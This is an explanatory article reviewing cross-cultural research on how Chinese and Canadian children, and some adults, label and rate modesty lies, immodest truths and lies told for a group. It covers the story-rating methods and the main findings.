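# Chinese and Canadian children's judgments of modesty lies and lies told for the group

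## What counts as a lie, and how children's judgments are measured

Since the 1990s, developmental psychologists have told children in China and Canada short stories in which a character lies or tells the truth, and asked them how good or bad the statement was. The best-known stories involve a *modesty lie*, a false statement that hides or plays down the speaker's own good deed or achievement. For example, a girl secretly tidies the classroom, then tells her teacher that she didn't do it. Chinese children come to approve of such lies as they grow older, while Canadian children tend to disapprove of them at every age. Later experiments studied *collective lies*, which benefit a group the speaker belongs to, such as a class or a team. Much of this research grew out of a collaboration between Kang Lee, who was at Queen's University in Ontario when many of the early studies appeared, and Fen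 Xu and Genyue Fu, then at Hangzhou University in eastern China.

The findings are often summarized as "Chinese children approve of some lies," which is ambiguous. The children might not consider the girl's denial a lie, or they might consider it a lie and still think well of it. Even if they think well of it, they might not say the same thing in her position.

### The elements of a lie

A lie is usually defined as a false statement that the speaker believes is false and makes in order to deceive the listener. Vendetti, Kamawar and Andrews (2019), in *Theory of Mind and Preschoolers' Understanding of Misdeed and Politeness Lies*, give the example of Naia, who has broken a vase and tells Holly that she hasn't. To lie well, Naia has to keep in mind what really happened, what Holly already knows, and the false belief she wants Holly to have.

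Philosophers disagree about whether a lie must be false. Under the traditional definition, as set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), to lie is to tell another person something one believes to be false, intending that person to believe it is true. The entry gives the example of Jean-Paul Sartre's story "The Wall", in which a prisoner tells his guards that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He thinks he is sending them to the wrong place, but the comrade happens to be there. By the traditional definition the prisoner lied, although what he said was true. Experiments with children mostly avoid this problem, because the liars in the stories used say things they know to be false.

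The intention to deceive is harder to determine. A servant who tells an unwelcome visitor "Madam is not at home" may expect the visitor to understand that Madam doesn't want company. If so, the servant has not lied under the traditional definition, because he did not want the visitor to believe the literal words. A husband who says his wife's ugly new dress looks good on her does want her to believe him, so he is lying even though he is being kind.

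A modesty lie could fall on either side of that line. A champion who says "I'm really not very good" to people who have just watched her win may be being polite in a way that everyone present understands. In the children's stories, though, the teacher asks who did the good deed, and the child who did it says "not me" or says it was someone else. The teacher may well end up with a false belief about who deserves the credit, which makes the statement a lie by the traditional definition, even if the motive is generous.

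### How convention enters

*When Honesty Meets Modesty* (Ma, Chen and Yik, 2026) uses Kang Lee's account of lying as its framework. In this account, lying has an intentional component and a conventional one. The intentional component is that the speaker knows the truth and sets out to change what the listener believes or does. The conventional component is that the customs of the speaker's society make some false statements more acceptable than others.

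Children seem to grasp intention before they grasp modesty norms. According to the research that Ma and colleagues review, by the age of four they reliably tell lying from truth-telling, think better of truth-tellers, and distrust people who have deceived before. They do not recognise modesty as a social norm, or foresee how others will judge someone who follows or breaks it, until around eight, so an experiment confined to preschoolers could easily miss a cultural difference that appears later. On Lee's account, Chinese and Canadian children could agree entirely about what the girl in the classroom knows and intends, yet disagree about whether custom makes her denial a good thing to say.

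In *The definition of lie*, the linguist Eve Sweetser (1987) gave convention a larger role. She argued that the English word "lie", like "red", has good and poor examples and a blurry edge rather than a checklist of necessary and sufficient conditions. In her view, the best examples fit a folk model, a set of everyday assumptions about what talk is for. In this model, people ought to help and not harm one another. Knowledge helps, so a speaker should inform and not misinform. People normally have decent grounds for what they believe, so a speaker who sincerely reports a belief passes on something that counts as knowledge. Someone who states what she does not believe therefore misinforms her listener, and so harms him.

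That reasoning holds only when people are talking to exchange information. A guest who praises a dull dinner is being polite; the truth would hurt, and a false compliment may help. The assumption that misinformation harms does not hold here, which removes part of the reason for calling the compliment a lie. If a culture also expects courtesy when people talk about their own good deeds, its members may not consider a modest denial a lie at all.

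Some evidence from adults fits this prediction closely. In *Chinese and Canadian Adults' Categorization and Evaluation of Lie- and Truth-Telling*, Fu, Lee and colleagues (2001) found that Canadian adults labelled false statements that concealed the speaker's own good deeds as lies, whereas Chinese adults did not. An earlier study of children's evaluations by Xu and Fu (1998), which asked whether moral development is universal, also supported Sweetser's model. Older Chinese children fit the model less well, because convention changed how they evaluated a modest denial but not whether they considered it a lie. Ma and colleagues, summarising earlier experiments, note that these children rated characters who denied their good deeds as modest and morally good while recognising that the characters had lied.

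Younger Chinese children also sometimes change what they call a lie depending on whom it benefits. In *The influence of mutually beneficial and self-beneficial situations on the lying behavior*, a 2025 experiment with four- and five-year-olds, children were more likely to call a false statement the truth when it benefited both parties than when it benefited only the speaker. They also judged it more positively and were more likely to predict that they would say it themselves. The size of these last two effects is uncertain because the paper reports identical statistics for both, which looks like a copying error. Five-year-olds labelled false statements more accurately than four-year-olds did, so some of the mislabelling probably reflects age rather than a considered view that helpful falsehoods aren't lies.

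### From a story to a number

This research starts from the 1932 work of the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget. He held that young children call almost any false statement a lie, including honest mistakes, and judge how bad it is by how far it strays from the facts or whether it brings punishment. He thought they begin to judge a lie by whether the speaker meant to deceive as they grow older.

Piaget's successors turned his interviews into a more standard task. A character does something good or bad, an adult asks who did it, and the character answers truthfully or falsely. The child then judges the answer. Lee, Cameron and colleagues (1997) ran the first experiment to compare Chinese and Canadian children's judgments of such answers, reported in *Chinese and Canadian Children's Evaluations of Lying and Truth Telling*. They gave children aged seven, nine and eleven four stories, two about a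 good deed and two about a bad one, each ending with a teacher's question and a lie or a truth in reply.

The task is useful because it pairs each kind of deed with both a lie and a truthful answer. A child who hears about a good deed may feel warmly towards the character whatever the character says next. Because the good deed is in both the lying and the truthful version, a difference between the two ratings must come mainly from the statement. The truthful version contains an *immodest truth*, a true statement in which the speaker claims credit for a good deed or achievement. Children who approve of modesty should rate the denial higher and the honest claim lower.

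Researchers usually ask the child two questions after each story. For *labelling*, the child says whether the statement was a lie, the truth or, in some studies, something else. For *rating*, the child says how good or bad it was, usually on a seven-point scale. Younger children may need help with the numbers, so some experimenters have used gold stars for goodness and black spots for badness. Vendetti and colleagues thought even these were too complicated for preschoolers and adapted their scales. Other experiments replace the scale with a *forced choice*, in which the participant must pick between an honest person and a liar.

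A child who can label a lie may have no settled view of how bad it is, so the two need to be measured separately. Vendetti and colleagues told 99 Canadian preschoolers eight stories, four about misdeeds and four about politeness. The four-year-olds identified lies and truths better than chance but rated the two about the same. The five-year-olds rated lies as worse than truths, and lies about misdeeds as worse than polite ones. In some earlier studies, children wrongly labelled honest mistakes as lies but still judged them differently from real lies.

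How children judge lies is a separate question from whether they tell them. Courts in North America have often asked young witnesses whether they know what a lie is and whether lying is wrong, assuming that a child who answers well will testify truthfully. In *Children's Conceptual Knowledge of Lying and Its Relation to Their Actual Behaviors*, Talwar, Lee and colleagues (2002) tested this assumption with 123 children aged three to seven. The children heard about Katy, who ate a candy her teacher had forbidden and then denied it. At every age, at least three quarters of those who answered called the denial a lie, and older children rated it more harshly than younger ones. When asked what they would say if they had disobeyed their mother and broken a glass, 75% said they would admit it.

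The same children played a guessing game for a prize. The experimenter told them not to peek at a toy, then left the room. A hidden camera showed that 101 of them peeked, and 75 of those denied it when the experimenter came back and asked. Once Talwar and colleagues controlled for age, the children's answers about Katy and the broken glass did not predict who would lie. In a second experiment, with 103 other children, the liars had labelled Katy's denial correctly more often than the confessors.

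This result is limited evidence because most of the children gave the approved answers, which left little variation to test statistically. The three-year-olds' answers did vary, but that check included only about twenty children. The lies also hid a small misdeed, and hiding a good deed involves different temptations. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat children's ratings of lies as predictions of whether they would lie themselves. A Chinese child who rates a modest denial highly is reporting what she thinks of it, and perhaps what she thinks she ought to think.

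### Four kinds of lie

The studies sort lies mainly by whom the falsehood serves or protects.

| Kind of lie | What the false statement is for | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Modesty lie | Hiding or playing down the speaker's own good deed or achievement | A boy who picked up the litter in the playground tells his teacher it wasn't him |
| Collective lie | Benefiting a group the speaker belongs to | A girl tells a contest judge that her class team had no outside help, though it did |
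| Politeness lie | Sparing the listener's feelings | A child tells his grandmother that he loves the sweater he plans never to wear |
| Antisocial lie | Hiding the speaker's own misdeed, or harming someone else | A child who broke a window says that her brother did it |

Some papers call collective lies "blue lies", and politeness lies are better known as white lies. Children get mixed instructions about politeness lies. According to *Face Culture and Prosocial Value Conflict*, a 2026 study of Chinese children's white lies, adults encourage children to be honest in most settings but also teach them, openly or through hints, to hold back a truth that might hurt someone.

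Children in Western samples rank at least some of these kinds of lies in the order an adult would expect. Bussey (1999), in *Children's categorization and evaluation of different types of lies and truths*, found that 72 children aged four, eight and eleven rated antisocial lies as the most serious and white lies as the least. They still rated lying as worse than telling the truth, so the milder rating for white lies did not mean they approved of them. The Chinese ratings of modesty lies drew attention because they went further, falling on the good side of the scale.

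The categories can overlap. The girl who lies to the contest judge helps her classmates but cheats the other team, so a child could reasonably classify her statement as loyalty or as antisocial lying. Modesty lies are not purely selfless, since a reputation for modesty benefits the liar where people admire modesty.

### Why compare China and Canada

Researchers chose China and Canada for their contrasting values. *Collectivism* stresses the interests and harmony of the group, while *individualism* stresses the interests and choices of the individual. Psychologists have usually placed China towards the collectivist end and Canada towards the individualist end. These are cultural tendencies, and many people in either country will not fit them.

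The prediction for modesty lies is based on harmony, because a child who disclaims credit keeps the peace by not raising herself above her classmates. Ma and colleagues note that China has long treated modesty as a key virtue and that schools teach it directly. For example, the official third-grade language textbook on the mainland includes a parable in which boasting leads to conflict. They suggest that people in individualist societies may approve of a modesty lie without regarding modesty as central to good conduct.

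The prediction for collective lies depends on loyalty instead. *Moral Evaluations of Lying for One's Own Group* (2016) examined the question in China because of the emphasis there on children's ties to their groups. This prediction is separate from the one about modesty. A modest speaker gives something up, whereas a collective lie benefits the speaker's own side, possibly at the expense of others, so a culture could value modesty without excusing collective lies.

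Nationality is also a rough stand-in for values. *Prosocial lie-telling in preschoolers*, a 2023 study of 94 Chinese Canadian and European Canadian children, includes separate predictions for a child's ethnic background and for how collectivist the child's parents were, which at least allows for the two to differ. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, reported that when researchers asked Chinese and American children to explain their judgments of a character who lied or told the truth, few in either country mentioned concern for others. If children in two countries can agree that a statement is false and still disagree about whether it was good to say, anyone who says everyone values honesty has to specify which falsehoods that value rules out.

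## Story ratings of children who deny their own good deeds

Bad weather keeps Alex's class indoors at recess, so he tidies the classroom for his teacher. When she comes back, she says that someone has cleaned the room and asks Alex if he knows who it was. "I did not do it," he answers.

This story comes from *Chinese and Canadian Children's Evaluations of Lying and Truth Telling*, which began the comparison between China and Canada. The researchers asked children to rate first Alex's tidying and then his answer as good or naughty.

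### The 1997 experiment

The Chinese sample had 120 children, 40 each at ages seven, nine and eleven. The Canadian sample had 108, with 36 seven-year-olds, 40 nine-year-olds and 32 eleven-year-olds. Each child was alone with an experimenter and heard the four illustrated stories, two about good deeds and two about bad ones.

According to tutor2u's *Lee et al. (1997)* (2021), a study guide for psychology students, the experimenter stopped twice in each story, first so the child could rate the deed and then so the child could rate what the character had told the teacher. Children used a seven-step chart that ranged from three red stars ("very, very good") to three black crosses ("very, very naughty"), with a blue circle for neither good nor naughty. The experimenter explained the words and symbols again at every question, alternated whether "good" or "naughty" came first, and varied the order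 of the stories.

Chinese and Canadian children gave similar ratings to the good deeds, and also to the bad deeds. Asking about the deed separately was useful because if Chinese children had cared less about tidy classrooms, their ratings of Alex's answer would have been hard to interpret.

Each child heard one of two sets of stories, assigned at random. In the "social" set the deed directly affected another child, and in the "physical" set, which included Alex's story, it affected only objects. Each combination of age and story set had twenty Chinese children and between fifteen and twenty Canadians. Groups that small can reveal a large difference between countries, but they are weak evidence on finer points, such as whether seven-year-olds react differently to the two sets.

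| What the character did and said | Canadian children | Chinese children |
|---|---|---|
| Did a good deed and admitted it | Good, at a similar level at every age | Good, but less so with age |
| Did a good deed and denied it | Bad, but less so with age | Bad at seven, good by eleven |
| Did a bad deed and confessed | Very good | Very good |
| Did a bad deed and denied it | Bad, and generally worse with age | Bad, and generally worse with age |

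The two rows about misdeeds are the best evidence that the Chinese children had not simply become more accepting of lying in general. The same eleven-year-olds who approved of Alex's denial condemned a child who denied doing something bad to escape blame, and thought very well of one who confessed.

In those rows, only the youngest children departed from the pattern. Chinese seven-year-olds judged denials of misdeeds less harshly than older Chinese children did when the story was about objects, and Canadian seven-year-olds judged them less harshly than older Canadian children did when the story was about another child. Each group had so few children that these differences may be due to chance.

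By age nine, the Chinese children already rated the denial positively overall (second row). The Canadian children's ratings in that row also rose with age but never became positive. Children in both countries may therefore become somewhat more accepting of modesty lies as they grow up. The Chinese children differed from the Canadian children in that their ratings of the denial rose further, and they also came to rate a child who truthfully claimed the credit less favourably.

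### Calculating the modesty effect

The *modesty effect* is the finding that Chinese participants rate modesty lies higher, and immodest truths lower, than Western participants do. Expressing it as a single number takes two subtractions. The first, done separately for each country, takes the rating of the immodest truth away from the rating of the modesty lie. The second takes the Canadian result away from the Chinese one:

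Modesty effect = (Chinese lie rating − Chinese truth rating) − (Canadian lie rating − Canadian truth rating)

The averages in the next table are invented to show the arithmetic. They follow the pattern of the 1997 results on a scale from −3 (three crosses) to +3 (three stars).

| Group (invented averages) | Modesty lie | Immodest truth | Lie minus truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian, age 7 | −1.5 | +2.0 | −3.5 |
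| Chinese, age 7 | −1.0 | +1.5 | −2.5 |
| Canadian, age 11 | −1.0 | +2.0 | −3.0 |
| Chinese, age 11 | +1.5 | +0.5 | +1.0 |

At age seven, the difference is −2.5 minus −3.5, or 1 point. At eleven, it is +1.0 minus −3.0, or 4 points. The claim that the difference grows with age refers to this increase.

The 4-point total at age eleven is the sum of two differences. The Chinese children in the example rate the lie 2.5 points higher than the Canadian children do, and the truth 1.5 points lower. A study can find one difference without the other. For example, people might admire a modest denial and still see nothing wrong with an honest claim.

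Comparing only how the two countries rate the lie could mislead, because children in one country might give higher ratings in general. If every Chinese child in the example gave every statement one extra star, the ratings of the lie and the truth would both rise by one point, and the first subtraction, between those two ratings, would cancel the increase.

The subtraction does not correct for one group using the ends of the chart more than the other. If the Canadian eleven-year-olds had avoided the extremes and all their ratings were half as large, their difference would be −1.5 instead of −3.0, and the effect would shrink from 4 points to 2.5. But halving the ratings cannot make a negative difference positive, so if one country's children rate the lie above the truth and the other's rate it below, the way they use the chart cannot fully explain the disagreement.

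In 1997, Chinese and Canadian children gave similar ratings to lies and truths about bad deeds, so the difference between them was specific to good deeds. If Chinese children had minded all lies less and valued all truths less than Canadian children did, the same two subtractions would also have given a positive number for the misdeed stories.

### What the stars and crosses leave out

Rating each statement by itself shows whether children think a modest denial is good or only less bad than boasting. A forced choice between Alex, who denies tidying up, and a child who admits to it cannot show this, because children who pick Alex might like both answers or dislike both.

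The disadvantage of story ratings is that children never have to choose between the characters. A child can give Alex two stars for denying his good deed and an honest classmate one star for admitting to one, and still prefer the classmate as a friend. When Ma and colleagues made Chinese participants choose, most preferred the honest person, even when the other person had lied out of modesty.

Averages also hide disagreement. A class's average could be zero because every child pointed to the blue circle, or because half the children gave two stars and half gave two crosses. A table of averages would not distinguish a class with no strong view of modesty lies from one that was sharply divided over them.

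The ratings also don't show why a child chose a star. A child might approve of Alex because he didn't seek praise or because he spared his classmates a comparison. She might also be repeating what her teacher says about good pupils, especially since the adult with the chart may seem like a teacher. The word "naughty" makes the reasons harder to infer because children often use it for disobedience. A Canadian child who calls the denial naughty may mean only that pupils should answer their teacher's questions truthfully.

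In the story, Alex's denial loses him some credit and keeps one small fact from his teacher. Nobody else is blamed, and the story ends before the teacher could mistakenly thank another pupil. Children's approval of this lie doesn't show how they would judge it if it caused trouble for somebody. Nor does it show that they would tell the lie themselves, and the earlier experiment with the forbidden toy gives reason not to assume they would.

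### Do the children think it is a lie?

The 1997 experiment left out an obvious question. The researchers never asked the children whether Alex's answer was a lie.

In *Taiwan and Mainland Chinese and Canadian children's categorization and evaluation*, Lee, Xu and colleagues (2001) put that question to children in Taiwan, mainland China and Canada. The children were the same ages as before and heard the same kinds of story, but this time they labelled each statement as well as rating it.

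Most children in all three places labelled the lies as lies and the truths as truths, but their ratings of statements about good deeds differed in the same way as before. In both Taiwan and mainland China, older children rated the denial more favourably and the honest claim less favourably than younger children did. Canadian children of every age rated the denial as bad and the honest claim as good.

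The older Chinese children were therefore making a narrow exception for a statement that most of them recognised as a lie.

Lee and colleagues, who named the finding, attribute the trend to Chinese children's growing awareness that they should be modest about their good deeds. The trend also appeared in Taiwan, so it can't be specific to mainland schools. Whether we can infer the cause from the matching results depends on what the two school systems have in common.

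Some evidence from the United States suggests that children's ratings also depend on the situation. *Children's moral evaluations of lie-telling and truth-telling in modesty contexts*, a 2016 master's thesis, tested children at an elementary school in South Texas that was about 60% Hispanic. Its stories added a partner, because earlier research had found that children behave more modestly towards someone they are working with. The American children tended to rate a modest denial of a good deed above an honest claim. The ten- and eleven-year-olds also tended to rate the denial higher than the seven- and eight-year-olds did.

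That looks like the Chinese pattern, which readers of the usual summary would not expect from North American children. A child who says "I did it" after working with a friend leaves the friend out, and listeners may object to that unfairness more than to the boasting. Alex worked alone, so he had no partner to slight. The thesis is a single study at one school, and it did not test Chinese children on the same stories, so it can't show whether the two countries would still differ if both groups heard about partners. It is evidence against the idea that North American children reject modesty lies on principle.

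### Adults and the word "lie"

Chinese adults' ratings continued the trend seen in the children. In the experiment by Fu and colleagues, the adults rated denials of good deeds positively and truthful claims to them negatively. Children in the 1997 study had rated truthful claims less favourably as they got older, but still rated them as good. A habit of giving more stars or avoiding the extremes could not explain why the adults rated the lie as good and the truth as bad.

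Chinese adults, unlike the children, did not call the denials lies. An eleven-year-old Chinese child typically thinks that Alex told a lie and that it was a good thing to say, while a Chinese adult agrees that it was good to say but doesn't think it was a lie.

This could be a disagreement only about the word "lie". A Chinese adult might agree that Alex knew who had tidied up, said something false, and wanted his teacher to believe it, but still not call it a lie because she uses the word only for falsehoods that deserve blame. She and a Canadian who called it a lie would then agree about everything that happened in the classroom.

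Alternatively, the adult may have a different view of what happened. She might think that a teacher who hears "I did not do it" from a blushing pupil knows who did it, and is no more deceived than a visitor who hears "Madam is not at home". Alex would then not have lied under the traditional definition either. A Canadian who agreed about the teacher might well stop calling the denial a lie too.

Two follow-up questions could separate these possibilities, which a yes-or-no question about lying cannot do. After the story, researchers could ask who the teacher now thinks tidied the room, and who Alex wanted her to think it was. An adult who answers "someone else" to both but still says it wasn't a lie is using the word "lie" in a narrower sense, while one who answers "Alex" has a different idea of how teachers and pupils talk.

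Sweetser's account, in which custom helps to decide what counts as a lie, would allow for either. It predicts the children's answers less well, because they live with the same customs but apply the label strictly. Perhaps schoolchildren call any statement that doesn't match the facts a lie, and learn when lying is acceptable before they learn which false statements don't count as lies. Or the adults may have grown up using the word differently. Each group answered only once, so we don't know whether the children who called the denial a lie would stop doing so as adults.

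### The comparison two decades later

A newer study makes the adults' refusal look less firm. In *Older adults are more approving of blunt honesty than younger adults*, O'Connor, Kea and colleagues (2022) gave a questionnaire to 401 people in Canada, Singapore and China. About half the participants in each country were university students, with an average age of around 20, and the rest were people aged 60 or over recruited at community events. The characters in the stories were adults of the participant's own gender and country. In the two modesty stories, a character had donated money or won an award, and either lied or told the truth about it.

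Participants labelled each statement as a truth or a lie and rated it from −3 to +3. Then they imagined that the character had said the opposite, and labelled and rated that statement too. About 95% of the labels were correct.

That figure covers every kind of story and all three countries, so it doesn't show how many Chinese participants called the modest denials lies. However, O'Connor and colleagues analysed ratings only where the participant had labelled the statement correctly, and their degrees of freedom imply that 400 of the 401 participants remained in the analysis of modesty lies. Nearly all the Chinese participants must therefore have called at least one of the two denials a lie.

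The questionnaire made it easy to call a modest denial a lie, though, because its rating question asked how good or bad it would be to tell a lie, or the truth, in that situation. The result shows that Chinese adults can classify modest denials as lies when a form offers only those two options. They might still avoid the word "lie" in conversation. On balance, this favours the view that the adults in the 2001 study knew the statement was false but reserved the word "lie" for statements they blamed people for making.

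Participants in China judged modesty lies less harshly than participants in Canada or Singapore, who did not differ from each other. Country was associated with about 7% of the variation in these ratings after controlling for age. Ratings of immodest truths did not differ significantly between the countries, so the ratings reproduced only half of the modesty effect.

These Chinese adults rated the modest liar more kindly, but they did not rate the person who admitted to the donation or the award more harshly. This conflicts with the 2001 finding that Chinese adults rated such truths negatively. The choice of stories may explain some of the conflict, since a prize is usually public and saying "yes, I won" when asked is hardly boasting. The comparison was also somewhat weaker because only about 335 participants remained in that analysis.

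In Canada and Singapore, older adults judged modesty lies much more harshly than students did, while in China the two age groups rated them about the same. Older adults in all three countries thought better of immodest truths than students did. If these differences reflect ageing, approval of modesty lies rises in childhood and, in some countries, falls again late in life. But the researchers surveyed everyone only once, so the differences could just as well reflect generations with different upbringings.

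The same check gives a less clear result here than it did for the 1997 children. Chinese adults also judged lies about misdeeds less harshly than Canadian adults did, and they approved less of telling the truth about them. Country was associated with about 11% of the variation in ratings of truths about misdeeds, more than for modesty lies. Part of the gap between China and Canada on modesty lies could therefore come from a milder attitude to lying in general among Chinese adults.

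The misdeeds were theft and an affair. The adults may have disagreed where the children had agreed because confessing to an affair can hurt someone in a way that confessing to a playground offence does not. Singaporeans did not differ significantly from Chinese participants in how they judged lies about misdeeds, but they judged modesty lies clearly more harshly.

The study also tested the usual explanation, that collectivism makes people approve of modesty. Participants answered thirty questions about how they saw themselves, such as whether they consulted their family before important decisions. On a scale from 1 to 6, average collectivism was 4.37 in China, 4.22 in Canada and 4.15 in Singapore. Average individualism did not differ significantly between China (4.36) and Canada (4.45). People with higher collectivism scores approved more of politeness lies, but neither score predicted ratings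 of modesty lies.

O'Connor and colleagues were surprised, because earlier studies had found such a link. They suspect that the questionnaire partly explains the result. For example, it counts a wish to compete as individualist, although people may compete to bring honour to their family. Even so, a gap of 0.15 points on a six-point scale seems too small to explain much of the difference between China and Canada. Ancestry is no better an explanation. Most of the Singaporean participants were ethnic Chinese, and even these participants were less accepting of modesty lies than those in China.

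## Story experiments on lying for one's group

If collectivism affects how people judge lies, the effect should be clearest with collective lies, because loyalty to a group is the main reason for telling them. In the main experiments, that loyalty conflicts with a friend's interests or the child's own.

In one story, Bianca and her close friend Guilherme belong to the school basketball team. Guilherme is the best player, and the team needs him to win, but he would be happier playing soccer. Bianca finds out that the soccer team has an opening, and Guilherme asks her whether any other team is looking for players. If she tells him, he will leave and the basketball team will stop winning, but if she says no, he will stay on the team and remain unhappy.

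Fu, Xu and colleagues (2007) wrote this story and others like it for *Cross-Cultural Differences in Children's Choices, Categorizations, and Evaluations of Truths and Lies*, a study of Chinese and Canadian children aged seven, nine and eleven. The names Bianca and Guilherme come from the Brazilian version in *For whom is it worth lying?* (Arruda and Souza, 2020), which changed little else.

### Choosing a side

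The 2007 paper reports four experiments. They differ in whose interests conflict with the group's, and in what the children had to do.

| The child's task | Group against a friend | Group against oneself |
|---|---|---|
| Say what she would do as the character | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
| Label and rate what the character said | Experiment 3 | Experiment 4 |

In some stories, the group's interests conflict with the child's own, so lying for the group can be a sacrifice. In one, a basketball team's best player has hurt her arm before an important game, and the coach asks if she is okay to play. Lying would give the team a better chance of winning but put her arm at risk.

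A single answer to such a story is hard to interpret. A child who would tell Guilherme about the soccer team may care about honesty, or may just care about Guilherme. The researchers therefore also wrote stories that work the other way round, where the lie helps the friend and the truth helps the group. Arruda and Souza gave each child two stories of each type and counted lies for the group and lies for the individual separately, from 0 to 2. The sum of the two scores shows how willing a child is to lie, and the difference between them shows whose side she takes. Four perfectly consistent children would score as follows:

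| A child who always ... | Lies for the group | Lies for the friend | Total lies | Group minus friend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tells the truth | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| sides with the group | 2 | 0 | 2 | +2 |
| sides with the friend | 0 | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| lies | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |

A child who always sides with her team tells as many lies as one who always sides with her friend. Children in two countries could therefore respond to these stories very differently even if they were equally willing to lie.

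According to Arruda and Souza's description of the 2007 results, Chinese children tended to protect the group, while Canadian children tended to protect the friend or themselves at all three ages. Only the Chinese children's choices changed much with age. Chinese eleven-year-olds told fewer lies for a friend than younger Chinese children did, and when the choice was between the group and themselves, Chinese children favoured the group more as they got older.

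### Minding a lie less

A child who says she would lie for her team may still think the lie is bad. Either answer hurts someone in these stories, so she may think both are bad and pick the one she minds less. Experiments 3 and 4 come closer to measuring approval, because the children rated a statement the character had already made.

Most children in both countries correctly labelled the lies and truths, but their ratings differed by country. Chinese children rated a lie that helped the group and harmed an individual less negatively than a lie that helped an individual and harmed the group. They also rated a truth less positively if it helped an individual at the group's expense. Canadian children showed the opposite pattern.

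Rating a lie "less negatively" is a weaker result than the one for modesty lies, because the lie may still be rated bad. For example, on a scale from −3 to +3, Chinese children might give lies for the group an average of −1 and lies for a friend −2, while Canadian children did the opposite (these numbers are invented). Children in the two countries would disagree about which lie was worse, but both lies would be rated bad in both countries. Chinese nine-year-olds, by contrast, already rated a modest denial as good on average.

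Together, the choices and ratings suggest that many Chinese children would tell the lie and still think it somewhat bad. These views are consistent, and an adult who covers for a colleague may feel the same way.

Later summaries sometimes omit this distinction. *The influence of mutually beneficial and self-beneficial situations on the lying behavior* describes earlier work in which Chinese children valued collective lies more than selfish ones. It concludes that children in collectivist societies tend to "appreciate" collective lies, which is a stronger claim than the 2007 ratings support.

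The game in that 2025 experiment is also a poor test of loyalty to a group. The group was just two players. One hid two prizes and then told the other where to look. If the second player believed a false answer and chose the wrong box, both won a prize. The lie therefore benefited the player who was deceived, whereas Guilherme is worse off if he believes Bianca. Preschoolers who judge the hider's lie kindly may simply see it as helpful.

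### Class, school and country

Loyalty to a country is more abstract than loyalty to a basketball team, a small group whose members know one another, so a child might learn it later. In *Development of Cultural Perspectives on Verbal Deception in Competitive Contexts*, Dmytro, Lo and colleagues (2014) compared groups of different sizes. They recruited 180 Canadian children of European descent and 180 children from China's Han majority, all aged 8 to 16. In each story, a character in a competition said something that helped or harmed either the character alone or their class, school or country. The children labelled the statement as a lie, the truth or something else, then rated it and explained their rating.

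Chinese children rated lies that helped a group less negatively than Canadian children did, and rated truths that harmed a group more negatively. These judgments were stronger when the group was larger.

The Chinese children also marked down honest answers given at the group's expense, so they apparently saw such honesty as a fault in itself. Greater tolerance of lying would not explain those ratings. Older Chinese children in the modesty experiments similarly thought less of truthfully claiming credit.

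*Moral Evaluations of Lying for One's Own Group* followed the same question into late adolescence, with Chinese participants aged 9 to 17. They rated lies told to benefit a team that represented the speaker's class, school or country. The 17-year-olds rated all of these lies less negatively than the younger participants did. The kind of group that earned the most leniency also changed with age:

| Age | Lies they criticised least |
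|---|---|
| 9 and 11 | For the speaker's class |
| 13 | For the speaker's school |
| 17 | For the speaker's country |

Seventeen-year-olds were most lenient about lies for a country, and nine-year-olds about lies for a class. Teenagers becoming more tolerant of lying could explain the overall rise in leniency but not this difference, so something about the groups themselves must have mattered. Perhaps a nine-year-old has a strong tie to her classmates and only a vague idea of what it means to represent China.

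These ages complicate the finding that Chinese children were more lenient about lies for larger groups, because the nine- and eleven-year-olds were not most lenient about lies for the country. The two results are compatible if the older children produced most of the size effect. This fits Dmytro and colleagues' report that Chinese children's judgments became more nuanced with age. But the oldest participants in that study were 16, and the 13-year-olds in the other study still favoured the school over the country, so the match isn't perfect.

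Everyone in the 2016 study was Chinese, so it can't show that the widening of loyalty is a Chinese trait. *Development of moral reasoning in situational and cultural contexts* (Lo, Fu and colleagues, 2020) offers a partial comparison. Its participants, aged 7 to 17, judged lies told to protect groups of various sizes and truths that harmed them. Older Chinese participants' judgments reflected collective values, while those of Canadians of European descent were more individualist. Chinese Canadians' judgments varied between the two.

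A conference poster by Shao, Fouladirad and colleagues (2018), *Situational Factors in Youths' Moral Judgments*, reports that Canadian adolescents cared more about protecting a best friend than a compatriot. The researchers saw this as a sign of individualist values. This is weak evidence, because adolescents in most places would presumably put a best friend ahead of a stranger of their own nationality. Researchers would need to tell the same stories in China to find out whether Canadians do so unusually often.

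### When the team has cheated

So far, Chinese children have consistently seemed to judge lies for a group less harshly than Canadian children do. But in *Are there limits to collectivism?*, Sweet, Heyman and colleagues (2010) found that Chinese children judged such lies more harshly than American children did. The study included 374 children aged seven, nine and eleven, about half from a city in eastern China and half from the United States.

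Jarrett (2010), in *Are children from collectivist cultures more likely to say it's okay ...*, describes stories in which a group cheated and one of its members then lied or told the truth about it. One team got extra friends to help in a tug-of-war, and another had older children help with its entry in a drawing competition. The Chinese children judged the lies less favourably than the American children did.

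This result reverses the usual finding, so it is harder to dismiss than a failure to find any difference. A small sample or a clumsy rating scale might hide a real difference between countries, but neither would normally reverse it. The researchers also included Fu, Heyman and Lee, who had helped to establish the usual finding in the 2007 paper, so a rival laboratory's methods can't be the explanation.

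Sweet and colleagues thought the Chinese children were responding to what they saw as "a more salient moral aspect of the situation", so context matters as well as culture. They did not conclude that the children were individualists. On this reading, a child can care about her team and still think that cheating matters more.

After the ratings, the researchers asked some of the children why the character had lied or told the truth. In both countries, the children tended to mention the character's own interests, for example that she wanted to win. If they saw the lie as selfish, even though it fits adults' definition of a collective lie, then the Chinese children's harsh ratings may be weak evidence of what they think of loyalty.

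That can't be the whole explanation, because Chinese children still leaned towards the group in stories like the one about Bianca, who also gains if her basketball team keeps winning.

A more important difference is that nobody has broken a rule in Bianca's story. The basketball team has a legitimate interest in keeping its best player, and Guilherme has one in leaving, so a child who sides with the team is choosing between two fair claims. The tug-of-war team has no fair claim to its win. An honest answer would take away only its unfair advantage, while the lie harms opponents who followed the rules.

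The 1997 experiment supports this explanation, because the Chinese children who approved of Alex's modest denial condemned denials of misdeeds. A lie about a team's cheating also conceals a misdeed, even if it is told out of loyalty.

The competitive setting is a less likely cause, because Dmytro and colleagues also set their stories in competitions, and the Chinese children judged more mildly than the Canadians.

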